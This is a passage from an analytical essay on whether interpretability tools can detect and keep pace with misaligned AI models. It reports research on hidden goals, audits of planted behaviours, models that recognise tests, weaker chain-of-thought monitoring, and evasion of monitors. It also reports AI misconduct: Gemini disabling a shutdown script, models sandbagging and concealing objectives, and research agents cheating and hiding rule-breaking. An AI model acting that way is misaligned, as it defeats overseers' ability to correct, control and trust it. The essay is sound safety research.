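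The claim about building a safer AI is technical, the claim about Facebook is about competition, and either could be true without the other. A developer might never find a repair even if it had no rivals, and one that did find a repair might be overtaken by a rival that skipped it.

### Trying again after a warning

Yudkowsky is right that detecting misalignment doesn't fix it, but a developer that detects it can discard the model and train another. This can help even if nobody ever learns to repair a misaligned model. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90 per cent of the available training ideas produce a misaligned model, and developers have a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones would pass, and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones.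 Developers who try ideas at random until a model passes therefore have a 50 per cent chance of getting an aligned one, compared with 10 per cent without the test. They would need between five and six attempts on average.

A commenter on the post points out that the ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is too hard for any idea to work, and a 20 per cent chance that half of them do. The average success rate is still 10 per cent. But developers who keep trying until a model passes now have only an 18 per cent chance of an aligned one, because in the hard case a misaligned model eventually passes by mistake. Repeated failures would at least be a hint that something was wrong, since if the first five models all failed, the chance that half the ideas work would fall from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

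Developers can do better than random retries if their tools also show why a model failed. There is some evidence that findings inside a network can lead to a fix, though the flaws were small. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used SAE features to identify and remove a bias in a classifier. Deleting gendered words from the text also did well on that task, so the fix may not have needed interpretability. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAE features to discover that their examples of harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then cleaned the data. Neither case is much like removing a hidden goal from a capable AI.

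Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes a more ambitious use of detection, in which researchers try out ways of preventing or removing misalignment and check each one against the detector. This requires a detector that would catch the same model again if it were still misaligned. If the first detection was luck, a later negative result wouldn't show that a fix had worked.

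### A rival that deploys anyway

Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader holds back or builds only a weak, safe model, this just delays the danger, because someone else will build a stronger one.

A two-year lead also limits how many attempts a developer gets. In the example where ideas fail independently, each new model has an 18 per cent chance of passing the test. If training and auditing a model takes six months, the developer gets four attempts, with a 55 per cent chance that at least one passes and a 27 per cent chance of ending up with an aligned model. If each attempt takes two months, the developer gets twelve, and those chances rise to 91 and 45 per cent. Faster auditing would therefore help a cautious developer, even if it did nothing to restrain a careless one.

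The lead could also grow if the finding persuaded rivals or governments to slow down. Redwood Research doubts that internal evidence would be enough to persuade them. People who might have to stop a profitable project would find it easier to dismiss a suspicious feature than a record of the model sabotaging its operators' work. Redwood Research still thinks internal evidence could win some additional support for safety measures and change how people who accept it act. It could also help people understand why a model's action was so bad.

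By the four-case test, the technical premise is pace-independent, because finding a flaw in today's model doesn't provide a repair either. The competitive premise is level-dependent, because a careless rival becomes a mortal danger only once models are powerful enough, however slowly they get there. Neither premise requires a capability jump. The full argument is rate-dependent, because it also requires the rival to reach that level before anyone finds the repair. Yudkowsky says that people would work out how to align AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also says that either a time limit or a single critical attempt would be a terrible threat by itself, so he wouldn't consider slow progress safe.

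### Training on the detector's verdict

In item 27, Yudkowsky warns that training a model against a detector of misaligned thoughts partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes the misaligned ones harder to detect. The same problem arises whenever people optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. If a government judges schools only by exam results, a school can raise them by teaching better or by drilling pupils on likely questions, and the more it drills, the less the results show about what pupils know. Training likewise rewards a model for not triggering the detector, whether its misaligned thoughts are gone or just undetected. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of alignment after such training, even if the detector was accurate beforehand.

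The usual reply is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares the two uses with the same numbers as before. If training penalises failing the test, and a tiny change could turn any misaligned model that fails into one that passes, almost every model will pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then probably about 10 per cent, the same as with no test. If developers use the test only on finished models, that chance is 50 per cent.

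The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by, without explaining why, to translate a sentence, and soon finds a French speaker. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence. The first person to see it looks up the translation, so Bob learns almost nothing about whether that person speaks French.

In real validation, developers look at the scores of earlier models before deciding what to try next, so they can gradually fit their methods to the test. According to the post, this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test directly. If only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a weak test, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. Several detectors would help if their errors were independent.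 In the original example, a model that passed two independent tests would have a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, though developers would need about eleven attempts to find one.

A response, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to treating training and validation as completely separate. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment, and it may be better to train on some detectors and hold others in reserve. Training on a good proxy could produce more aligned models and avoid expensive retries. But the reserved detectors are informative only if they don't fail on the same models as the detectors used in training, which is hard to check. Training on detectors also makes Redwood Research's proposal harder to carry out, because when an alarm stops, researchers may not know whether they have fixed the model or lost the ability to detect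 the problem.

Item 27 doesn't depend on the pace of takeoff, since training against a detector could spoil it even for a present-day model. Keeping the detector out of training is a good answer, but competition makes this harder to do. If each model takes months to train and a rival is close behind, a developer will be reluctant to discard five models in a row that the detector flags, and may be tempted to train the model until the detector stops flagging it.

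### Segerie's case for doing without interpretability

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, went through 20 proposed uses of interpretability and argued that other methods would serve most of them better. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would have done so through ordinary prompting. Go players, for example, learn from Go programs by studying the programs' moves rather than their weights. Segerie had also run two hackathons on spurious correlations, and none of the participants used interpretability even though he strongly encouraged it.

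He particularly favoured reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He thought that early human-level systems would need to write down much of their reasoning to plan a takeover, so monitoring the text would be easier than monitoring the activations. He also pointed out that interpretability attracts many junior researchers who could be doing more useful work.

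Segerie's observation that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use in leading products is out of date, because Anthropic has since steered a model away from recognising tests as part of a pre-release audit. Commenters at the time replied that unimpressive results so far don't rule out better ones. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some of the criticisms, such as the danger of optimising against a detector, would apply to almost any technique for building aligned models. Still, Segerie's main claim is about how methods compare, and researchers have made many of those comparisons since 2023.

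### SAE probes against simpler ones

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users' harmful intentions. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. Some contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

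An ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on those prompts, because a probe that could use only a few meaningful features seemed less likely to learn accidental patterns. But a probe using a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts and distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

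The SAE also seems to have discarded relevant information, because an ordinary probe did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or the model had no single concept of it.

They concluded that SAEs weren't useless but that the field had probably invested too much in them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on other probing tasks. SAEs at first seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong alternative. The researchers had wanted SAEs to do better, which makes the negative result more credible.

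These results support Segerie's complaint that interpretability researchers often failed to compare their methods with simple ones. But the simple method that beat the SAE was a probe on the model's activations, so the results are also quite good evidence for an interpretability tool that needs much less compute than an SAE.

### Blind audits for hidden behaviour

Auditing games, like the one Olah's team played with image classifiers, test more directly whether tools can find a problem that nobody has pointed out. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate, and three found it. SAEs were useful in the investigation, so the study is a counterexample to Segerie's prediction, and the best-known one.

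This result only partly supports interpretability, though. The auditors also had training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and one member of the research group later acknowledged that searching the data by meaning had proved a good alternative. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

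Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could investigate repeatedly. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, the versions combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

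| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Varied openings that the model's answer has to continue | 51.6% |
| Varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied passages that the model completes outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box, meaning they use only what a model writes. White-box tools, which use its internals, sometimes helped. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. When one model was biased against AI regulation, the agent identified the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with an SAE,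 and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

Part of the problem was the agent, a relatively small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes ignored useful evidence or followed false leads. For example, steering a model towards honesty could make it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them. SAE features related to programming contests suggested that a model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better agent might get more out of the same tools.

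The hardest models are a problem for Segerie's side too. Among those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is also unclear whether success in these games would carry over to flaws that developers haven't planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers usually implant the hidden behaviour with narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues say this may leave a small, readable change in the network, which could make their models easier to audit than one that developed the same behaviour in ordinary training.

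### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved to pragmatic interpretability partly because of results like those on SAE probes. The team now advises researchers to choose a task on current models that would show progress towards a safety goal, and to try the simplest methods first. It says researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit and then check whether their findings help with a measurable task.

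One of the team's investigations could serve as an example in Segerie's post. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. They did not need to look at its activations. In later work by another organisation, some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

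Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is the wrong way to judge basic science. He said so in reply to Segerie and again when the DeepMind team announced its change of direction. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He thinks the prospect of a more principled understanding of deep learning is enough to justify interpretability.

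Nanda's team grants that the most important discoveries might come from undirected work, and wants part of the field to continue it. But the team thinks this work already gets more than its share of attention because many researchers find it the most appealing. They also say the hard part is working out which ideas deserve years of persistence. Ngo's examples don't help with that, because they are all ideas that succeeded. His defence also depends on having enough time. If understanding takes 30 years to become useful and dangerous models arrive in five, it can fail to help the people deploying those models even if the science is excellent.

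A critic writing in 2026 makes a different objection to the pragmatic turn. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, yet the DeepMind approach compares this work with less demanding methods that don't use internals. The critic expects the surviving projects to be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. One example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things that aren't there.

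That is a good reason not to mistake a high score for understanding, but a weaker reason to reject the tool. Auditors could still use it, as they could a probe, once they had measured its error rates. Some tasks do test understanding. Nanda's team accepts a correct prediction about how a model will respond to an intervention as evidence of progress, and extracting a hidden goal is largely a test of whether researchers understand the model. But such predictions are harder to compare than scores, so the critic may be right that researchers will choose what to work on based on scores.

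### When a model stops giving itself away

Black-box tools depend on what a model reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with a planted bias stated it and how often a black-box audit found it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *Pando* by controlling how honestly models explained themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules involving up to four of ten facts. Some models gave the true rule as their reason, some gave no reason, and others confidently gave a false one. For example, a model might base its decision on whether anyone was keeping logs but claim to have considered the user's trustworthiness.

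An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking for its reasons worked at least as well as using any white-box tool. When it gave no reason or a false one, tools that measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact raised prediction accuracy by three to five percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the question, whether or not those facts affected the decision.

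Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions an auditor has seen, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. If A is the best possible accuracy in predicting the decision Y on a new input X, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much the tool reveals about the decision to someone who already knows everything else. If it reveals nothing new, it can't improve the prediction. If it reveals 0.005 nats (a unit of information), it can improve accuracy by at most five percentage points. The formula makes part of Segerie's objection exact, because when the model has already told the auditor everything relevant, I is zero.

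Segerie's objection is pace-independent under the four-case test, because the comparisons supporting it involve existing models. But it could weaken as models improve. A model good at concealment would leave black-box auditors with less to work with, and its internals might then be the best remaining evidence, if anyone had tools good enough to read them. In a gradual takeoff, auditors could watch their black-box methods lose accuracy and shift effort to interpretability in response. A capability jump could make those methods fail before a replacement was ready, so the possibility of a jump counts against Segerie's advice.

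## Whether interpretability tools can develop alongside the models

Auditors can turn from black-box methods to interpretability only if working tools exist for the model they are auditing. The co-evolution claim is that interpretability tools can improve in step with the models researchers use them on. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that language models can take over the tedious work of sorting and labelling a network's parts, which would let the tools keep up with frontier models. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has an interest in this being true, though it concedes that success isn't guaranteed.

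If the claim is right, it answers the rate-dependent objections. It has five premises:

1. Successive models are alike enough that researchers can transfer their tools or rebuild them cheaply.
2. Researchers finish rebuilding before the next model matters.
3. AI speeds up interpretability at least as much as it speeds up the development of new models.
4. When a tool fails, researchers find out in time.
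5. Researchers can trust the AI that helps them.

### Reusing a probe on a model's successors

The first premise has the most direct evidence. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models developed from the same base. One was a chat model. The other was a reasoning model, distilled by training the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

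The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors, but the probes worked about as well as before. Tsatsos measured the probes' accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 for guessing). The probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models. On the successors, their scores changed by between -0.011 and +0.027.

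That may seem surprising, since a 75-degree turn ruined the deception probe in the earlier example of an ontology shift. But a moderate turn does little damage. If the two classes of prompt form round clouds of equal size, and the turn is the only thing that reduces the old probe's accuracy, then

AUC of the old probe = Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(AUC of a new probe)),

where θ is the angle and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If a newly fitted probe would score 0.90, the old one scores about 0.87 after a turn of 30 degrees and about 0.63 after a turn of 75. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes did somewhat better than this formula predicts, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect a probe's score.

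A probe's AUC can stay stable while its false-alarm rate changes, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, and a monitor also needs a cut-off. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. Auditors who reused such a probe would have to recheck its cut-off on prompts already known to be harmful or harmless.

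Transfer also depends on how the two models are related. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model. In another 2024 study, researchers found a direction that revealed when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. The direction also worked on other backdoored models made from the same base, but not on models made from a different one. Two models with equal benchmark scores may therefore need separate tools, while a model and its much more capable successor can sometimes share them.

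### How much further training breaks a tool

A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post worried that models would keep learning after release, so any interpretation of them would quickly become outdated. Nanda replied that he would expect tools to break only if the further training used a sizeable share of the original training compute, assuming nobody was training the model specifically to defeat the tools. Developers who could afford that much training could also afford to train a new SAE.

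Tsatsos's results are consistent with this. He also checked some models that had received only reinforcement learning after the base stage, and their activations had barely changed. But those were open models with modest training budgets, and a frontier developer may spend far more on reinforcement learning.

Nanda's assumption that nobody trains against the tools is important because such training can stop a tool from working. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models against a probe for harmful answers. When they left the probe fixed, the model's activations shifted across the probe's boundary, and the probe stopped detecting harmful answers. When they kept refitting the probe to the changed activations, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. Refitting the probe at all mattered more than whether they adjusted the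 existing one or fitted a new one from scratch. This is a small-scale example of co-evolution, since the researchers updated the tool during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

Refitting a tool can't always restore what it could read before. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes that read activations at the words of the text changed little. In four of six model families, however, probes at the position where the model forms its answer did worse on at least one set of texts when fitted to the post-trained model than when fitted to the base model. Some of the information there had become harder for a simple probe to read, so auditors may also have to look for it elsewhere.

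### Moving tools to a larger model

A larger successor usually has more numbers in each activation, so researchers can't directly apply a tool built for the smaller model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned two linear maps, one converting the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format and one doing the reverse. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, they converted the larger model's activation into the smaller model's format, ran the SAE on it, and converted the result back.

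The transferred SAEs were poor substitutes for new ones, leaving 21 to 42 per cent of the variance unexplained between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They were more useful as a starting point for training. On two much smaller models, training from a transferred SAE reached a high standard with 30 to 50 per cent less compute than training from scratch. That saving wouldn't make a complete dictionary feasible, given how far current dictionaries seem to be from complete.

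Transferred tools may also miss what is new in the larger model. Its activations must be converted to the smaller model's format before the old SAE can process them, and that format has room for fewer independent directions. If the larger model represents a new concept in a direction that this conversion discards, the transferred SAE can't detect it, and such a concept might be what auditors need to find. The models in each pair also came from the same family and were trained on the same data, which probably made the transfer easier than it would be between unrelated models.

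### Finding what changed

Researchers can look directly for how the new model differs instead of transferring old labels. This is called model diffing, and Olah's team was already working on it in 2019, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger suggested using it to track how a model changes during training.

One tool for this is the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn features that both models share, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error on both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model and kept those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

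They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Without specifying what to look for, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering the first increased or reduced Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics, and strengthening the second made Llama assert American superiority. They also took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it through the dictionary's shared features, and it had much the same effect on Qwen. Unrelated models can therefore share some tools if researchers first learn a translation between them, which here took 100 million pairs of activations.

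Diffing could greatly reduce labelling work, since people would need to read only the features that changed. But the new crosscoder often reported differences that weren't real. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, it found more of those 102 than the ordinary design did, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

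A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for exclusive features, about 5 per cent in the main comparison. The number of these features therefore doesn't measure how different the models are. If a new model had more new concepts than the reserved part could hold, some would be missing from the list.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

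When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0 per cent. Nanda's team later explained that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, so the tests no longer measured alignment.

Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations at different stages of training. Representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, and they became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. The researchers then steered the model away from recognising the tests. Tim Hua, who has worked on a similar project, says they steered with both SAE features and directions derived from contrasting statements,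 such as that a scenario was real or fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Nanda's team says the resulting misalignment rate was about 8 per cent, and that SAEs did no better than simpler steering.

This is the best example so far of interpretability tools keeping pace with a frontier model. A new ability had made the old tests less reliable, and interpretability researchers partly fixed them before the model's release. The example supports the second and fourth premises, at least for this one problem.

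The model's rate of misbehaviour in real use could be higher than 8 per cent, because steering may have left some recognition of the tests in place, or lower, because steering may also have disrupted the model's judgement in other ways. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to recognising tests. Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that test recognition wasn't the main reason for the better scores, because the model also improved in situations that it could easily have met in real use and so couldn't have identified as tests.

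The researchers also had an unusually clear warning, because the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. They might have noticed the problem much later if it had recognised the tests without mentioning them. Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released the next month. According to the system card, quoted by Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 often mentioned being tested and probably also recognised tests without saying so.

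In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Auditors can still detect this recognition in the model's internals, but they have to check each new model for it and work out how much it affects the test results.

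### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

Auditors lost some visibility with another model in 2026. OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

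Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In these tests, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The decline affects Astra's written reasoning, not the activations that interpretability tools read, so it doesn't show that probes or SAEs worked any worse on Astra. If anything, the decline makes these tools more important, and OpenAI said the results showed the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. But it also shows that a way of monitoring models can get worse from one model to the next, even as the newer model behaves better on most alignment tests.

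Astra's design may matter more for the first premise. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

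More loops would move more of the reasoning from the text into the activations. Researchers could in principle still read it there, but their existing tools might not work well. An SAE trained on a layer's activations during the first pass could be much less accurate on the third, when the layer is computing something different. A design change like this could make tools outdated even if the new model were only slightly more capable than the old one.

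### Whether AI helps interpreters as much as developers

The third premise is about how much AI speeds up tool-building relative to model development. If AI doubled the speed of both, the eightfold gap in the earlier example of tool lag would stay eightfold. If it tripled the speed of model development but only doubled the speed of tool-building, the gap would grow to about 23-fold.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up capability research, which produces better AI. In the other, AI speeds up safety research, which lets people use better AI safely. He hopes that the safety loop can keep up with the capability loop or help restrain it.

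There is some reason to expect AI to help capability research more than alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. They train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful once deployed. They can't safely test this by letting it happen, so they have to use substitutes, such as probes and simulated scenarios, and judge how far to trust the results.

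Automated research does well on the parts of alignment that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared the results.

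The agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvement across three to five benchmarks, which rewards a method for improving all of them. A method that closed 80, 80 and 5 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on three benchmarks would score 55 per cent with an ordinary mean but 32 per cent with a geometric mean. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-scoring method also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

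Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten kinds. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while the people were paid $150, so developers could afford a great deal of this work.

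None of this involved interpreting a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the task partly because benchmarks could measure success, and they contrast it with harder tasks such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem that ARC's reporter is meant to solve. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Some interpretability tasks, such as predicting when a feature will activate or finding a planted flaw, have similarly clear scores, and agents will probably help with those first. Whether success on planted flaws predicts success on real ones is much harder to score.

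Nanda is pessimistic about reliable interpretability, but he makes an exception for automated research. He thinks that "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" might well become available before superintelligence, and he doesn't feel he can predict what they would achieve. He still expects such systems to be more useful for overseeing and controlling other AI than for interpretability. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, so even moderately capable agents could multiply the amount of work the field does. But if model developers have the same agents, interpretability may still not catch up with the models.

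### Whether interpreters can trust the AI that helps them

Hubinger hopes that an "amplified" overseer, such as a person with AI assistants, could keep interpretability from declining once models pass human level. This depends on the assistants being trustworthy. If they are translating concepts that the person doesn't understand, the person can't directly check the translation.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan of this kind, in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. It starts with an agent that isn't scheming, which helps study its successor. If the successor passes, it joins the research on the next agent. The plan depends on small steps because each agent must be able to do the research needed to assess its successor. A capability jump could leave researchers with assistants too weak to understand the new model, so this plan is feasible only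 in a continuous takeoff.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent schemes, because agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice. Suppose an agent's early research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and training removes 95 per cent of the obvious errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. The total falls from 100 to 22, but 18 of the remaining 22 are subtle errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten agents could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people.

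Existing agents sometimes cheat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined 1,601 of their agents' runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others concealed that they had broken a rule. That rate is low, but it counts only detected cheating. The monitor that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have shared some of their blind spots.

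AI tools that interpret a model's activations can miss some of the information in them. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts, even though a simple probe can still find those concepts in the activations. Auditors could use probes to check an oracle, but only for concepts they chose in advance, and an oracle would be most useful for finding concepts they had not thought of.

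Another commenter under Nanda's post is more hopeful, arguing that the helping AI would need to pass only a fairly simple test. A capable model that is close to aligned would understand that people want it to be aligned. It would then either pretend to cooperate while protecting its own goals, or sincerely help improve its successors. Interpretability researchers would only have to find out whether deception was high and rising or low and falling, without checking every feature, which is much easier than proving a model safe. But this test would help only with agents that deceive on purpose, and Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about a sincere agent whose mistakes nobody notices.

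### Amodei's 2027 target

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei puts a date on the claim that interpretability tools can develop alongside the models. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which could mean the start or the end of that year.

By late 2026, the published evidence fell well short of the goal. Anthropic had used interpretability in real audits before release, and its investigation of Sonnet 4.5 found something important. But in AuditBench, white-box tools helped the agent only modestly on some models and slightly lowered its success on others. Even a much higher score on AuditBench wouldn't show that the tools detect most problems, because flaws that nobody planted could be harder to find. Anthropic may have better unpublished tools,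 but outsiders can't count those as progress.

In his longer, more cautious forecast, Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the tools could arrive at least three years after the models for which they matter most. Amodei hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even using the full two years wouldn't close a three-year gap, so the research would also have to speed up or the models slow down.

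His forecast assumed that interpretability would continue on its trajectory at the time, so automated research could bring the date forward. It could also bring forward the powerful models, so the outcome again depends on whether AI speeds up interpretability research more than capabilities research.

### Outdated tools and older gaps

Suppose a tool detects half of the serious flaws in today's models, and researchers adapt it so that it works equally well on each successor. Ten models later, the tool will have kept pace but will still miss half of the serious flaws, and a missed flaw in a much stronger model could do far more harm.

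Developing interpretability tools alongside the models could therefore fix tools that have become outdated. Researchers can refit a probe when the direction it reads has shifted, recalibrate its threshold, relabel features that have changed, and repair tests that a new model has learned to recognise. There is good evidence that some of these repairs work, though most of it comes from small models or a single audit.

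Keeping interpretability tools up to date with new models can't provide abilities that no earlier tool had. Nobody had a nearly complete explanation of the previous frontier model, a reliable way to find a trigger that no test had activated, or a probe known to catch lies that fool the people who label the training data. These require better tools than any that have existed. AI assistants might help invent them, but that is a more ambitious hope than the claim that tools and models can co-evolve, and the experiments on automated alignment research don't yet test it.

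Researchers could tell whether a new tool improves interpretability or merely replaces the previous tool by also running it on an old model. If it finds real flaws there that the previous tool missed, rather than only the same ones, interpretability has improved.
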